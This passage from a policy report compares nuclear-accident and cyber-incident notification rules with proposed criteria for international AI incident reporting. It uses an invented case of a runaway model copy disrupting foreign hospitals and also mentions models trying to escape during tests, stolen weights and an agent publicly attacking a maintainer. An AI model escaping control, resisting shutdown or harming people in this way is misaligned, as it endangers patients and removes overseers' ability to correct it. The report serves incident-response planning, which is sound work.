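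The drafters could work quickly because much of the preparation was already done. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions* (1987), describes IAEA guidelines from 1984 and 1985 on reporting accidents and giving emergency help. The United States had proposed such treaties in 1981, but its expert in Vienna said other countries had not been ready for them. The Soviet Union was already an IAEA member, so both sides in the Cold War had a forum they accepted. *The Option Space* concludes that governments should prepare institutions for AI before a disaster. The nuclear case supports this, although even a prepared text may not become politically acceptable until an accident happens years later.

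### What must a state report?

Article 1 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) covers accidents at the nuclear facilities of a state or of companies under its jurisdiction. It applies when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and may cross a border in a release that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". That state must then immediately notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, the countries that are or may be physically affected. The notice must give the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location.

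After its first notice, the state must promptly send whatever it knows about the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures. It only has to send what it knows at the time and update it later, so it can't delay because its investigation is unfinished. OpenAI gave Australia that kind of reason for its delay over the Medicare breach. Each state must also name a point of contact available at all hours.

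The treaty doesn't define how much radiation is significant. The Dutch expert in Vienna pointed out that the state where a release began would judge both whether it was significant and how likely it was to affect another country. Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed that a state also be required to notify others whenever a release led it to take emergency measures to protect its own people. Under this firmer rule, the Soviet Union would have had to report Chernobyl by 27 April, when it evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat. Some experts argued that the proposal went beyond their mandate, and it failed. Italy then refused to join the consensus on the treaty's scope.

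No outside body can overrule the origin state during an emergency, and the treaty sets no penalty for failing to give notice. If two states disagree about whether one of them should have given notice, they must first try to settle the dispute themselves. After a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out. A ruling might influence how governments handle later accidents, but it would come too late to warn anyone about the accident in dispute.

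The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which states "may" report under Article 3 but do not have to. Two of the five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, had resisted a broader duty. The US expert cited national security and said that such accidents were not hazardous enough to the public to need detailed rules. India's expert replied that if the weapons were as safe as their owners said, the owners would have almost nothing to report.

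The Soviet Union supported the treaty, and China had wanted its notification duty to cover any nuclear accident with effects abroad, though both countries defended non-interference strongly elsewhere. The objections in the record of the experts' final session were mostly about military secrets, narrow scope and vague wording, not about having to tell other countries. The treaty now has 136 parties, including Russia, China and the United States, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page.

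### Help on request

Under the other treaty, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1987), a state that needs help may ask any other party or the IAEA, even if the accident began elsewhere. A state that receives a request must reply promptly but can decline. Unless the two agree otherwise, the requesting state directs the work on its territory, while the helpers keep their own supervisor. The treaty gives nobody a right to send a team uninvited.

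The helpers generally have immunity from arrest for what they do on duty. In return, they must obey local law and must not "interfere in the domestic affairs of the requesting State". This ban on interference gives an affected state some reassurance when it lets foreigners in.

In the invented case, State C could use the same arrangement to bring in the developer's engineers from State A and decide which hospital systems they touched. However, the nuclear treaty also lets helpers charge for their work and normally makes the requesting state responsible for damage they cause, except through wilful misconduct. Luxembourg's expert objected that a country that had caused an accident could then bill the neighbour it had contaminated, and State C could fairly object to paying State A for the same reason.

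### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The Japanese government declared a nuclear emergency that evening. This was far more open than the Soviet response in 1986, but the disaster was on live television, so Japan could not have hidden it. Monitoring stations across the northern hemisphere later picked up traces of the radioactive release.

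Foreign experts could measure the radiation but could not see inside the plant. On 16 March the head of the American nuclear regulator mistakenly told Congress that a pool of used fuel at reactor 4 had lost its water. In April, when the plant released contaminated water into the sea, South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it beforehand. Other countries knew of the accident because they could detect it from outside, but they still depended on Japan for details and for notice of what it would do next.

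### The ruthenium cloud

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan told an informal network of European laboratories that it had found ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal not normally found in air. Laboratories in Austria, Norway and the Czech Republic reported it the same day. The highest reading in Europe, in Romania, was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, or about one radioactive decay every six seconds, which was too little to harm anyone.

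On 7 October the IAEA asked its 43 European member states for data and possible sources, and none reported an accident. Two days later, regional authorities in Russia's southern Urals denied that the ruthenium release had come from there. In November Russia's weather service said it had measured ruthenium in the area in late September, and Mayak, a large nuclear complex there, denied being the source.

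In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019), Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues compiled more than 1,100 air measurements to find the origin of the 2017 ruthenium cloud. The cloud contained almost nothing except ruthenium, which ruled out a reactor accident. Russian officials had suggested a burning satellite, but space organisations knew of none that had gone missing. The remaining evidence pointed to a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (2020) estimates the release at 250 terabecquerels, probably the largest accidental release ever from civilian reprocessing, and says that no country had accepted responsibility.

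Even if Mayak was the source, Russia could argue that it had no duty to notify, because the cloud was harmless by the time it reached other countries. But the treaty also covers releases that *may* matter abroad. Anyone who knew of such a large release when it began could hardly have been sure where the wind would take it or how much would arrive.

### The Nyonoksa explosion

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company. Russia had apparently been testing a nuclear-powered missile. Radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk briefly rose to between 4 and 16 times its normal level, according to Russia's weather service.

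Two days after the blast on 8 August 2019, the nearest stations in a global network that detects nuclear tests, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data. By 13 August only two of Russia's seven stations were still transmitting, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019). Russian officials blamed communication and network problems, which may have been true of some stations. But *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (Meduza, 2019) points out that the Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the missile test. The ministry therefore had a motive to switch the stations off.

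Russia accused the organisation behind the network of meddling, and a deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. That was a reasonable claim, since the test-ban treaty that would require it is not in force. Russia also told the IAEA that the notification treaty did not apply because the site was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. That argument was weak because Article 1 covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including military ones. Russia could more plausibly have argued that the missile was a weapon or that no dangerous radiation had left the country. Its complaint about meddling resembles a non-interference claim, but military secrecy more likely explains its silence.

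### When does it pay to admit an accident?

A simple model can explain why radiation usually makes silence a poor choice. Suppose that admitting an accident costs a government an amount D, through embarrassment and lost trade. If others discover an accident that it has hidden, it pays D plus an extra amount E for the concealment. If the chance of discovery is p, hiding the accident costs p × (D + E) on average. The government does better to admit it when

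p > D / (D + E)

Instruments abroad are almost certain to detect a very large release, so p is close to 1 and even a small E makes honesty the better choice. If p is only 0.1, E has to be more than nine times D for honesty to be the better choice.

The Soviet Union's silence about Chernobyl failed within three days and badly damaged trust in its government. The ruthenium cloud is a harder case for the model. Instruments quickly detected the release, but its source took much longer to establish, and Russia faced no obvious consequences for its denials. Discovery encourages honesty only if others can show which government was responsible and are willing to penalize it for the concealment. At Nyonoksa, an honest account might have revealed details of a secret weapon, which made D unusually large.

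The notification treaty probably helps a government that already wants to warn others, because it specifies what to send and to whom. There is much less evidence that it makes an unwilling government report an accident.

### What could outsiders see of an AI incident?

The chance of discovery would vary much more for AI than for large nuclear accidents.

| Incident | What people abroad could see | What might appear only in the developer's records | Would silence soon fail? |
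|---|---|---|---|
| A model disrupts foreign hospitals | The outage, the hostile traffic and the servers it comes from | Which model it is and how it got out | For the attack, yes; for the developer's role, perhaps not |
| Agents post messages on a public website | The posts | Which company's agents wrote them, and why | Probably, if anyone looks |
| An agent copies files from a foreign server | Entries in the server's logs | That an AI agent did it, and what its task was | Often not |
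| A thief copies a model's weights | Nothing until someone uses the copy | Signs of the theft | No |
| A model tries to escape during a test and staff stop it | Nothing | The whole event | No, unless an employee speaks out |

An AI incident would also be harder to trace to its source. Swedish experts could follow the wind backwards from Stockholm to the Soviet Union. Investigators can follow network traffic to a server, but an attacker can route that traffic through machines in other countries. The traffic may never have passed through the developer's country, which is why State C's trace in the invented case ends at State B. The attacker's code or messages might suggest which model was involved, as the filter in Stockholm pointed to a reactor. But different models can produce similar code, so the developer's logs might be the only firm proof.

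Larger releases of radiation are easier to detect, but the danger of an AI incident may have little to do with how visible it is abroad. The theft of a very capable model could be far more serious than the takeover of the German wiki, yet only the takeover would leave evidence that outsiders could find. For thefts and failed escapes, p depends mostly on employees, journalists and whoever has legal access to the company's records.

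Governments could still make other incidents easier to detect. The European laboratories that found the ruthenium cloud compared readings within hours through an informal arrangement between scientists, without waiting for their foreign ministries. Hospitals, cloud companies and national cyber agencies could compare signs of unusual AI activity in a similar way. They would need to agree beforehand on what to record and how to protect patients' and customers' data.

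## What have states agreed about cyber incidents that start on their territory?

When investigators trace a cyberattack to a server abroad, they usually need help from the country where the server is located. UN members have agreed on non-binding norms for how that country should respond. They have also set up several channels for such requests, some of which could be used to report an AI incident.

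### The norms of 2015

Experts from 20 states, including China, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom, agreed on eleven norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015). The General Assembly then called on all UN members to be guided by them. Under one norm, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" by cyber means. Under another, they should consider how best to exchange information, help each other and prosecute criminal and terrorist uses of computers.

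A third norm is the most relevant to the invented case because it protects critical infrastructure such as hospitals. States should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure has been hit by a cyber attack. They should also respond when the victim asks them to curb malicious activity coming from their own territory, "taking into account due regard for sovereignty".

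The experts did not explain that phrase. It could mean only that State C must leave the work inside State B to State B's authorities, which the law requires anyway, but a reluctant government could read it as permission to refuse to help. The first reading seems better, because under the second the norm would require almost nothing of the state whose help matters most.

The experts called all eleven norms voluntary, so a state that ignores a request doesn't break the law merely by departing from them. According to *Due diligence*, from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, some governments, including Australia and Estonia, also regard the norm on territory as a legal duty, while the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand have described it as voluntary.

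### What should a notified state do?

In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), experts from 25 states said that an affected state should notify the state from which the activity comes. That state should acknowledge the message, take reasonable steps to end the activity, and help establish whether anyone has committed a wrongful act. The experts do not expect it to monitor everything on its networks. If it lacks the skills to act, it can ask other states or private companies for help.

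The experts also tried to make it easier for states to reply. Acknowledging a notice does not mean that a state accepts the claims in it, and receiving one does not make the state responsible for the attack. The experts suggested common templates for requests and replies. A reply could confirm receipt and, where help is possible, give the timing, nature, scope and terms of that help.

In the invented case, State C's letter to State B at hour 20 is such a notice. But the experts set no deadline, so State B could acknowledge the letter three days later, after the hospitals had begun turning patients away, and still claim to have followed the norm. The health regulations, by comparison, give a government 24 hours to answer the WHO.

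The procedure also begins with the affected state, whereas the rules on outbreaks and nuclear accidents require the origin state to give notice first. The affected state has to trace the attack before it can notify anyone. State C's trace leads to State B, so the procedure would not prompt any message to or from State A, where the developer is.

The norms' wording fits attackers better than runaway software. An internationally wrongful act is a state's breach of its obligations, and the norm on requests for help concerns "malicious" acts. If a model has escaped and no person or government is directing it, State B could argue that neither term applies. But at hour 20, nobody in State B or State C knows that the model is acting undirected. An official who sees hostile traffic hitting hospitals would sensibly treat it as malicious until someone shows otherwise.

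### Can a responder touch a server abroad?

If State B doesn't reply, State C may want to access the server remotely, which might violate State B's sovereignty. The UN experts agreed that sovereignty applies to what states do with computers, and that each state has jurisdiction over the equipment on its territory, but they did not say whether a remote operation can breach sovereignty if it coerces nobody.

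Kurosaki sorts governments into three groups. France and the African Union, which has 55 members, hold that a state violates another state's sovereignty whenever it accesses computer infrastructure there without authorisation, whatever the effects. Most Western governments and Japan accept that sovereignty is a rule, but think an operation breaches it only if it causes physical damage or loss of function, or interferes with inherently governmental work. The United Kingdom has said since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty yet exists in cyberspace, and it relies on non-intervention instead. The United States has not taken a clear position on whether there is a separate rule. In 2021 it said that a cyber operation could violate international law "in certain circumstances".

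Kurosaki attributes these positions to national interest. A strict rule protects a country's own networks but limits what its intelligence agencies may do in other countries' networks. States that are mostly targets favour the strict rule, while Britain and the United States, which have powerful cyber agencies, prefer to avoid those limits.

Each side also has a legal argument. France can argue that a foreign police officer who enters a data centre to copy files violates sovereignty, so the officer should not be free to copy them remotely from their own country either. Britain can reply that states have entered each other's networks for decades, which makes it hard to show that custom forbids it.

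Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strict rule. He observes that a government accused of an intrusion usually denies the act rather than claiming a right to commit it, and under the Nicaragua judgment a denied breach leaves a rule intact. This is a good but incomplete answer to the British argument, since a spy agency would deny an operation whether or not it thought the operation lawful.

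The table shows what each view would mean for State C if State B has not consented. It does not cover any excuse that State C might have for a breach.

| What State C does to the server in State B | France and the African Union | Most Western states and Japan | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the logs | Breach | Probably no breach | No separate rule to breach | Unclear |
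| Stops the runaway copy and affects nothing else | Breach | Disputed: the copy loses its function, but nobody had authorised it | No separate rule to breach | Unclear |
| Disables the whole server, including other customers' services | Breach | Probably a breach | Unlawful only if it amounts to coercive intervention | Unclear, but a breach is more likely |

State C could not safely rely on its own view alone. If State C agreed with Britain and State B with the African Union, State C would think it had acted lawfully, but State B would treat it as an offender. State B's criminal law on hacking might also apply to the officials involved. To be consistent, State C would also have to accept similar access to its own servers.

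State B's consent would remove the whole problem, so for most incidents a quick way to ask for it is more useful than a better legal theory.

### The UN's list of contacts

Experts at the UN first discussed national contacts for cyber crises in 2013, and states agreed in 2022 to set up a global directory of them. The directory opened on 9 May 2024 with 92 states. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a history of the negotiations, records early concerns about sovereignty. Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were among those who warned that such measures must not become a means of interfering in a state's internal affairs. The negotiators put off the practical details because of concerns about sovereignty, neutrality and misuse.

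They still agreed to create the directory that year. Proposals for tests and exercises won little support at first, but became acceptable once their sponsors presented them as ways to make the directory work. In this case, the norms seem to have led to delay and careful wording, but they didn't prevent agreement.

By July 2026, 125 states, about two thirds of UN members, had joined the UN's list of contacts for cyber incidents. Each can name a diplomatic and a technical contact. To test the list, the UN's disarmament office emails the contacts and asks them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. The first simulated crisis took place in March 2025, and Canada spoke of a second in the autumn of 2026, according to a UN transcript of a meeting on 22 July. States have not yet agreed on a standard form for messages.

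It is less clear how many contacts would answer a real request. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, a transcript of the next day's meeting, Russia complained that some states had registered people who lacked the authority to deal with incidents or were not always reachable. It wanted member states to learn the test results so that they could deal with "dead contacts". The Dominican Republic also asked for response figures to be shared, and said that being listed as a contact does not mean someone can reply at any hour.

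In small countries, the problem is a shortage of staff. Nauru told the meeting that the same people often handle its cybersecurity, diplomacy and digital policy. Vanuatu said that a handful of its officials must operate every channel at once, including the directory, police networks and regional arrangements. A separate channel for AI incidents might fall to the same few officials and slow them all down.

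### Two requests to Russia

On 27 April 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, floods of traffic began to overwhelm the websites of its ministries, banks and newspapers. On 10 May Estonian prosecutors asked Russia for help with their investigation under a treaty on legal assistance. Russia refused on 28 June, more than a month after the attacks had ended, saying that the treaty did not cover the steps Estonia wanted.

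Russia answered a later request from the United States. In June 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin agreed in Geneva to begin talks on cybersecurity. Putin said afterwards that Russia had answered all American requests about cyber incidents while the United States had ignored Russia's, according to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, from the Russian think tank PIR Center. On 2 July the criminal group REvil attacked businesses in many countries through software from the American company Kaseya. Biden called Putin on 9 July and asked him to act against such groups. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service announced that it had raided 14 alleged members of REvil at the request of American authorities.

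Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later. In April a senior Russian official said that Washington had closed the channel for cyber talks.

Russia had a channel for both requests, so a missing procedure does not explain the different answers. Russia said it refused in 2007 because of the scope of a treaty, not sovereignty, and Estonia suspected that it was protecting the attackers. In 2022 the arrests suited Russia, which was negotiating with Washington while its troops gathered near Ukraine. Politics explains the outcome in these two cases better than doctrine. Both answers would also have come too late to help in an emergency, since one took seven weeks and the other about six months.

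### Why engineers answer each other

During the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, computer emergency response teams from Finland, Germany, Israel and Slovenia helped their Estonian colleagues identify and block the attack traffic. Most countries now have such a national team. The first was founded in the United States in 1988, after a student released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet much faster than he had intended.

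Response teams have reasons to cooperate even if their foreign ministries do not. An engineer who asks a colleague on another team to block an address does not have to say who is behind the attack, so the colleague can help without taking sides. Each team expects to need help in return, and they often know each other from exercises such as the one that ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, planned for May 2026 in Dubai. They also label information with colours that show how widely the recipient may share it. Under another of the 2015 norms, states should not attack each other's response teams or use their own for attacks.

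Tonga gave the UN an example of how this works. The country has had a national response team since 2016, and the team belongs to a network of Pacific teams. When attackers struck Tonga's health system in June 2025, partners it already had ties with helped quickly, and Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those it held responsible. Tonga asked its partners for help rather than the state where the attack began, so its example doesn't show that an origin state will stop an attack.

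The Dominican Republic drew a similar lesson from a crisis in Latin America in which criminals had used ransomware to lock up essential public services. It told the meeting that the diplomatic measures had built trust, but that direct technical cooperation between states had been the key. A shared severity scale had also helped other countries understand how serious the incident was.

Politics still affects these teams. Britain's national team is part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, and Russia's was set up by its security service. A foreign engineer who sends either team a list of unfixed flaws may wonder who else will see it. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST, the main international association of response teams, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. Technical channels can survive much ordinary rivalry, but the suspension shows that they can close when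 a war begins.

### When a request looks like an accusation

Governments often disagree about attribution, or who carried out an attack. According to the transcript of 23 July 2026, Russia told the UN that some states, particularly those that accuse others of cyber attacks, ignore the messages it sends through the directory for political reasons. It presented the directory as an alternative to such accusations. At the previous day's meeting, the United Kingdom had said that states that join the directory keep the right to name an attacker, and that the directory might be the wrong channel for dealing with a campaign that another state was sponsoring.

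Germany said that an unnamed state had repeatedly sent it identical messages through the directory. Germany's cybersecurity agency confirmed receipt and recommended involving a second authority, but the same messages kept coming. Germany called this irresponsible use. Pacific states asked members to use the directory proportionately and with consideration for small administrations.

It is unclear whether Russia and Germany meant the same messages. Either way, both sides have reason to hesitate. A state that hands over server logs may see them quoted in a public accusation against it. A state that receives many requests may suspect that the sender only wants a record of unanswered letters. The experts' assurance that a state admits nothing by acknowledging a request addresses some of these worries, but a government that distrusts the sender may still prefer to stay silent.

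A runaway model could be easier to discuss, because there might be no state to blame. If State C tells State B that it wants the server stopped and isn't accusing anyone, State B loses little by agreeing. State A has more to lose, since identifying the model would also identify a company and might reveal a failure of supervision.

### Police networks and their treaties

The 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime gives police their own channel for contacting each other across borders. About 80 states have joined it, including the United States, Japan, Australia and nearly all of Europe, but not China, Russia or India. Article 35 requires each party to keep a contact available at all hours for investigations into computer crime. Through these contacts, State C's police could ask State B to have the server's records preserved for at least 60 days. They would need to ask early, because a cloud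 company might wipe the evidence from the machine when it ends the rental.

Obtaining the records takes much longer. A committee of the convention's parties found in 2014 that formal requests for evidence commonly took 6 to 24 months. A party can also refuse to preserve or hand over evidence if it thinks this would prejudice its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. This gives State B a legal right to refuse on grounds of sovereignty, which is firmer than anything in the UN norms.

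Article 32 lets police access data stored in another party's territory without asking its government, but only if the data is public or the person with lawful authority to disclose it voluntarily agrees. Neither condition would help State C much. The parties' committee has advised that a service provider can rarely consent on behalf of its customers, and in the invented case the customer is a runaway program. The cloud company might be able to hand over some of its own business records. Article 32 also covers only access to data, so it would not allow State C's police to stop the program.

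The consent rule is narrow, but Russia has long objected to it as a breach of sovereignty. Russia stayed out of the Budapest Convention and promoted a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024, and more than 60 states, not including the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Article 5 requires parties to respect sovereign equality, territorial integrity and non-intervention. Under the same article, nothing in the treaty entitles a state to exercise powers on another state's territory that are reserved for that state's own authorities. The treaty has a round-the-clock network like the Budapest Convention's but no equivalent of the consent rule.

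The new cybercrime convention matters more for which countries might join than for its text, because it could connect police in countries that will not join the Budapest Convention. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The UN convention on organised crime needed the same number and took effect nearly three years after it opened for signature. At that pace, the new convention would take effect in 2028.

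Both treaties concern crimes, and the main computer offences require intent. If State C's police saw hospitals losing their records, they could reasonably open an investigation and use the network. If the model then turned out to have escaped by accident, there might be no offence to investigate, and State B could stop helping. Australia's government faced a similar doubt after the Medicare breach.

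### The new forum

Since March 2026 the UN has had a permanent forum for these questions, the Global Mechanism, which took over the directory. It held its first full session from 20 to 24 July and scheduled meetings of two working groups for 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office. One group deals with new threats to critical infrastructure, including those from changing technology, and the other with the skills and institutions states need to protect it.

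The forum decides by consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, warns that treating consensus as unanimity could slow the forum and dilute its results. Members already disagree about whether they need a treaty. Algeria, Cuba and Nicaragua favour binding rules. The United States told the July session that it would not support any wording suggesting new obligations were necessary, and that states should carry out the eleven norms they already have.

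Delegates talked about AI mainly as a tool that helps attackers find flaws and work faster. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, also records requests not to duplicate the discussions of AI governance taking place elsewhere in the UN. This is sensible for most AI policy, but cyber diplomats might leave an incident like the invented one to AI negotiators because it involves a runaway model, while AI negotiators might leave it to cyber diplomats because it involves an attack on hospitals.

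### Which channels could carry an AI incident today?

State C could use several existing channels within hours of tracing the traffic, and it would do well to try more than one.

| Channel | Whom it would reach | What it could carry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's abuse desk | Staff who can suspend the rental | A request to stop the program | The company decides |
| National response teams | Engineers in State B | Addresses, samples of traffic and requests to block it | Depends on earlier trust |
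| Budapest network | Police in State B, if both states are parties | A request to preserve the server's records | Needs a suspected crime |
| UN directory | Named diplomats and engineers in 125 states | A first message where State C knows nobody | Replies are voluntary and uncertain |
| Embassies and foreign ministries | Officials who can approve a visit or calm a dispute | Requests for consent, and assurances | Often too slow for containment |

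The response teams are the best of these contacts on the first day, though the abuse desk may get the program stopped sooner. The EU told the July session that the directory is for cases where states have no other means of contact, which seems about right. The directory would matter most between governments that rarely speak to each other, but they are also the least likely to believe each other.

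None of these messages would go to State A unless State C sent them more widely. At hour 20, State C could send a description of the traffic to response teams in every country with a major AI developer, without claiming to know that AI was involved. State A's team could pass the description to companies there. The developer in the invented case has been looking for its stray copy since hour 4 and might recognise it from the description, possibly several hours before hour 30, when the developer would otherwise have told its own government. This would need no new treaty, but it would work only if State A's team knew whom to call at the developer and the developer was willing to answer.

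A message from the developer to State C could still reach the wrong recipient, as OpenAI's warning to Services Australia did. The UN directory does not solve this, because it lists only governments, not companies. When negotiators discussed separate contact points for the private sector in 2022, several states had reservations, including China and the United States, according to Dominioni.

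## What would an international AI notification rule contain?

Nearly all existing rules on reporting AI incidents require companies to report to a regulator, but hardly any law requires the government that receives such a report to warn another government.

One exception is the European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which provides for cross-border notification when an incident affects two or more member states. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, the longer version of *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that NIS2 covers AI incidents only incidentally and doesn't coordinate with countries outside the EU. They conclude that a mandatory international arrangement specific to AI remains undeveloped.

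In many countries, companies have no duty to report to their own government either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* breaks a reporting duty into four elements: a body to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. The study found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting, but only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third covers only generative AI in Brazil's courts. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty at all: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

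None of the twenty hosts a developer of the most advanced models. The EU can still demand reports from foreign developers because they want to sell in its market. Peru has much less leverage, so it would probably depend on a warning from the developer's government. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led by experts from Beijing and Cambridge, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

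### When should a government send a warning?

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. They began with 27 candidates and dropped some that might seem obvious, such as intent, because officials can rarely establish it early on and the health regulations work without it. An assessor applies the criteria in order and reaches one of three results: escalate, which mobilises other countries; alert, which sends them information or support; or discard.

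| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | Discard if it fairly clearly was not; if unsure, keep the case open and investigate |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Discard if it is not |
| 3 | Has one of three especially dangerous events happened? | Escalate at once |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | Assess the group as a single incident |
| 5 | Has harm of a recognised kind reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate |
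| 6 | Does the spread of the harm call for international coordination? | Escalate or alert |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? | Escalate |
| 8 | Did a severe near miss reveal a weakness that other systems may share? | Alert; otherwise discard |

Criterion 3 requires no proof of harm. An assessor escalates if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has copied the weights of a model that would significantly help attackers and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer cannot confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down. The authors argue against waiting in these cases partly because the harm would probably be severe and permanent. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only once it has led to death or injury.

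These triggers still leave room for argument. The paper criticises the EU AI Act for using legal terms that staff cannot test under time pressure, but "significant" help to attackers is not much easier to test quickly. A government that wanted to stay quiet could say that the stolen model wasn't capable enough to count. This would be harder if governments had agreed beforehand on which models count, either by listing them or by setting a threshold on test results.

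Criterion 4 covers harms that look minor individually. It groups incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model, and happened within about 30 days of each other. The window is 60 days for a shared setting, such as companion chatbots, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models, because people take longer to notice those patterns. A developer can check for shared technical causes on its own, but only a body that receives reports from several developers could reliably detect the other two patterns. The *Mapping* study found no such body in any of its twenty jurisdictions.

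Under criterion 6, confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate an incident. If only one country has suffered harm, the assessor escalates the incident if the harm is still spreading, could cross a border, and would require someone abroad to act to contain it. If containment needs no action abroad, an alert is enough unless the harm is irreversible.

Criterion 7 uses a number, D, for the share of the change from the earlier state that nobody can reverse. It runs from 0, when everything can be restored, to 1, when nothing can. The assessor estimates D separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology, and restoring the society around it. If nobody can regain control, D is 1 for control and for both kinds of restoration. In the invented case, State B might stop the copy on its servers within minutes, which would bring D for stopping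 the process close to 0. But if another copy had already moved elsewhere and nobody could reach it, D for regaining control would be 1.

The first estimate of D should be the worst one consistent with the early reports. This follows an idea from environmental economics that when damage may be permanent and information is poor, it is worth keeping options open until people know more. A false alarm does less to close off options than a delay, because a government can withdraw the alarm later but can't recover the lost time. The argument gets weaker if false alarms become common, because other governments will stop acting on alarms.

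### Ten test incidents

The authors tested the criteria on ten documented incidents and variations of them. Five qualified for escalation. In one, hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Two involved Russian propaganda: an influence campaign funded by military intelligence, and a network of more than 280 websites that planted false stories for AI models to learn from. The other two were Grok's sexualised images and psychological harm among chatbot users.

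Two incidents led to alerts. In one, researchers took under three minutes to open an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and found about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

The paper excludes the remaining three. AI's role in an alleged ricin plot in India was unconfirmed. In Canada, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations before the user carried out a school shooting, but ChatGPT was a missed source of warning, not a cause. The Israeli army's reported use of AI to identify targets was excluded because it was military.

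That last result doesn't fit the authors' description of criterion 2, in which they say they exclude no domain. The test applies a military exclusion to the incident they consider the most severe of the ten. They suggest that a later version could refer such cases to another body, or at least record them. Until someone settles whether the exclusion applies, two governments could follow the same procedure and reach opposite results on a military system.

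The paper also gives two explanations for the Grok result. In one passage, the images crossed the severity threshold when assessed together. In another, no single category of harm rose above level 3, and the case escalated because the harm had spread across borders. Officials working under time pressure will probably also read the scale in different ways, since the researchers who wrote it did so with time to think.

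Part of the problem is that the top levels of the scale describe tangible harms. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity fit none of the descriptions, and the scale does not raise the score when the victims are children. The authors call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm.

Psychological harm from chatbots also has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of its weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harm on that scale always crosses borders, so the case would stay escalated indefinitely under criterion 6. One proposal is to copy financial regulators, who accept that some fraud is always happening and react when losses rise above an agreed level. For chatbots, developers would first have to measure the same thing in the same way.

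The time windows can also close too early, since investigators linked some of the Russian incidents only months or years after they happened. The same could easily happen with OpenAI's agents, because the company found the June breaches by searching old records in August. Criterion 6 depends on whether the affected country can cope by itself, which nobody has assessed in advance. The paper suggests an annual self-assessment like the one countries already complete under the health regulations.

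The authors chose and scored the incidents themselves, and they accept that other assessors might decide differently. The test is good evidence of where the criteria fail, but it can't show how often the criteria would give the right answer in an emergency.

### The criteria applied to the invented case

At hour 4, the developer in State A has found signs of a stray copy but has not confirmed that the model is its own. The assessment would continue, because criterion 1 keeps unclear cases open. Criterion 3 then applies because the developer can't confirm that it is able to shut the copy down, so the case escalates at once.

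It is less clear whom the developer or State A should warn. The nuclear treaty of 1986 requires a state to notify the countries that radiation may reach, which can be roughly predicted from the wind. But at hour 4, nobody in State A knows where the copy is running or what it will attack, so the warning would have to go to every participating government, or to one office that forwards it. A warning sent that widely would embarrass State A more and would be more likely to leak. The first message should therefore contain little more than the type of model, what it can do, and how to recognise and block its traffic.

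State C could reach the same result, but only later. By hour 20 it has traced the traffic to State B. The disruption is still growing, it came from across a border, and stopping it at the source requires action abroad, so it meets criterion 6. But State C believes this is an ordinary cyberattack, so its officials have no reason to open a procedure for AI incidents. A better rule might let an affected state start the process for any severe, unexplained attack on its networks, much as the health regulations cover disease of unknown cause.

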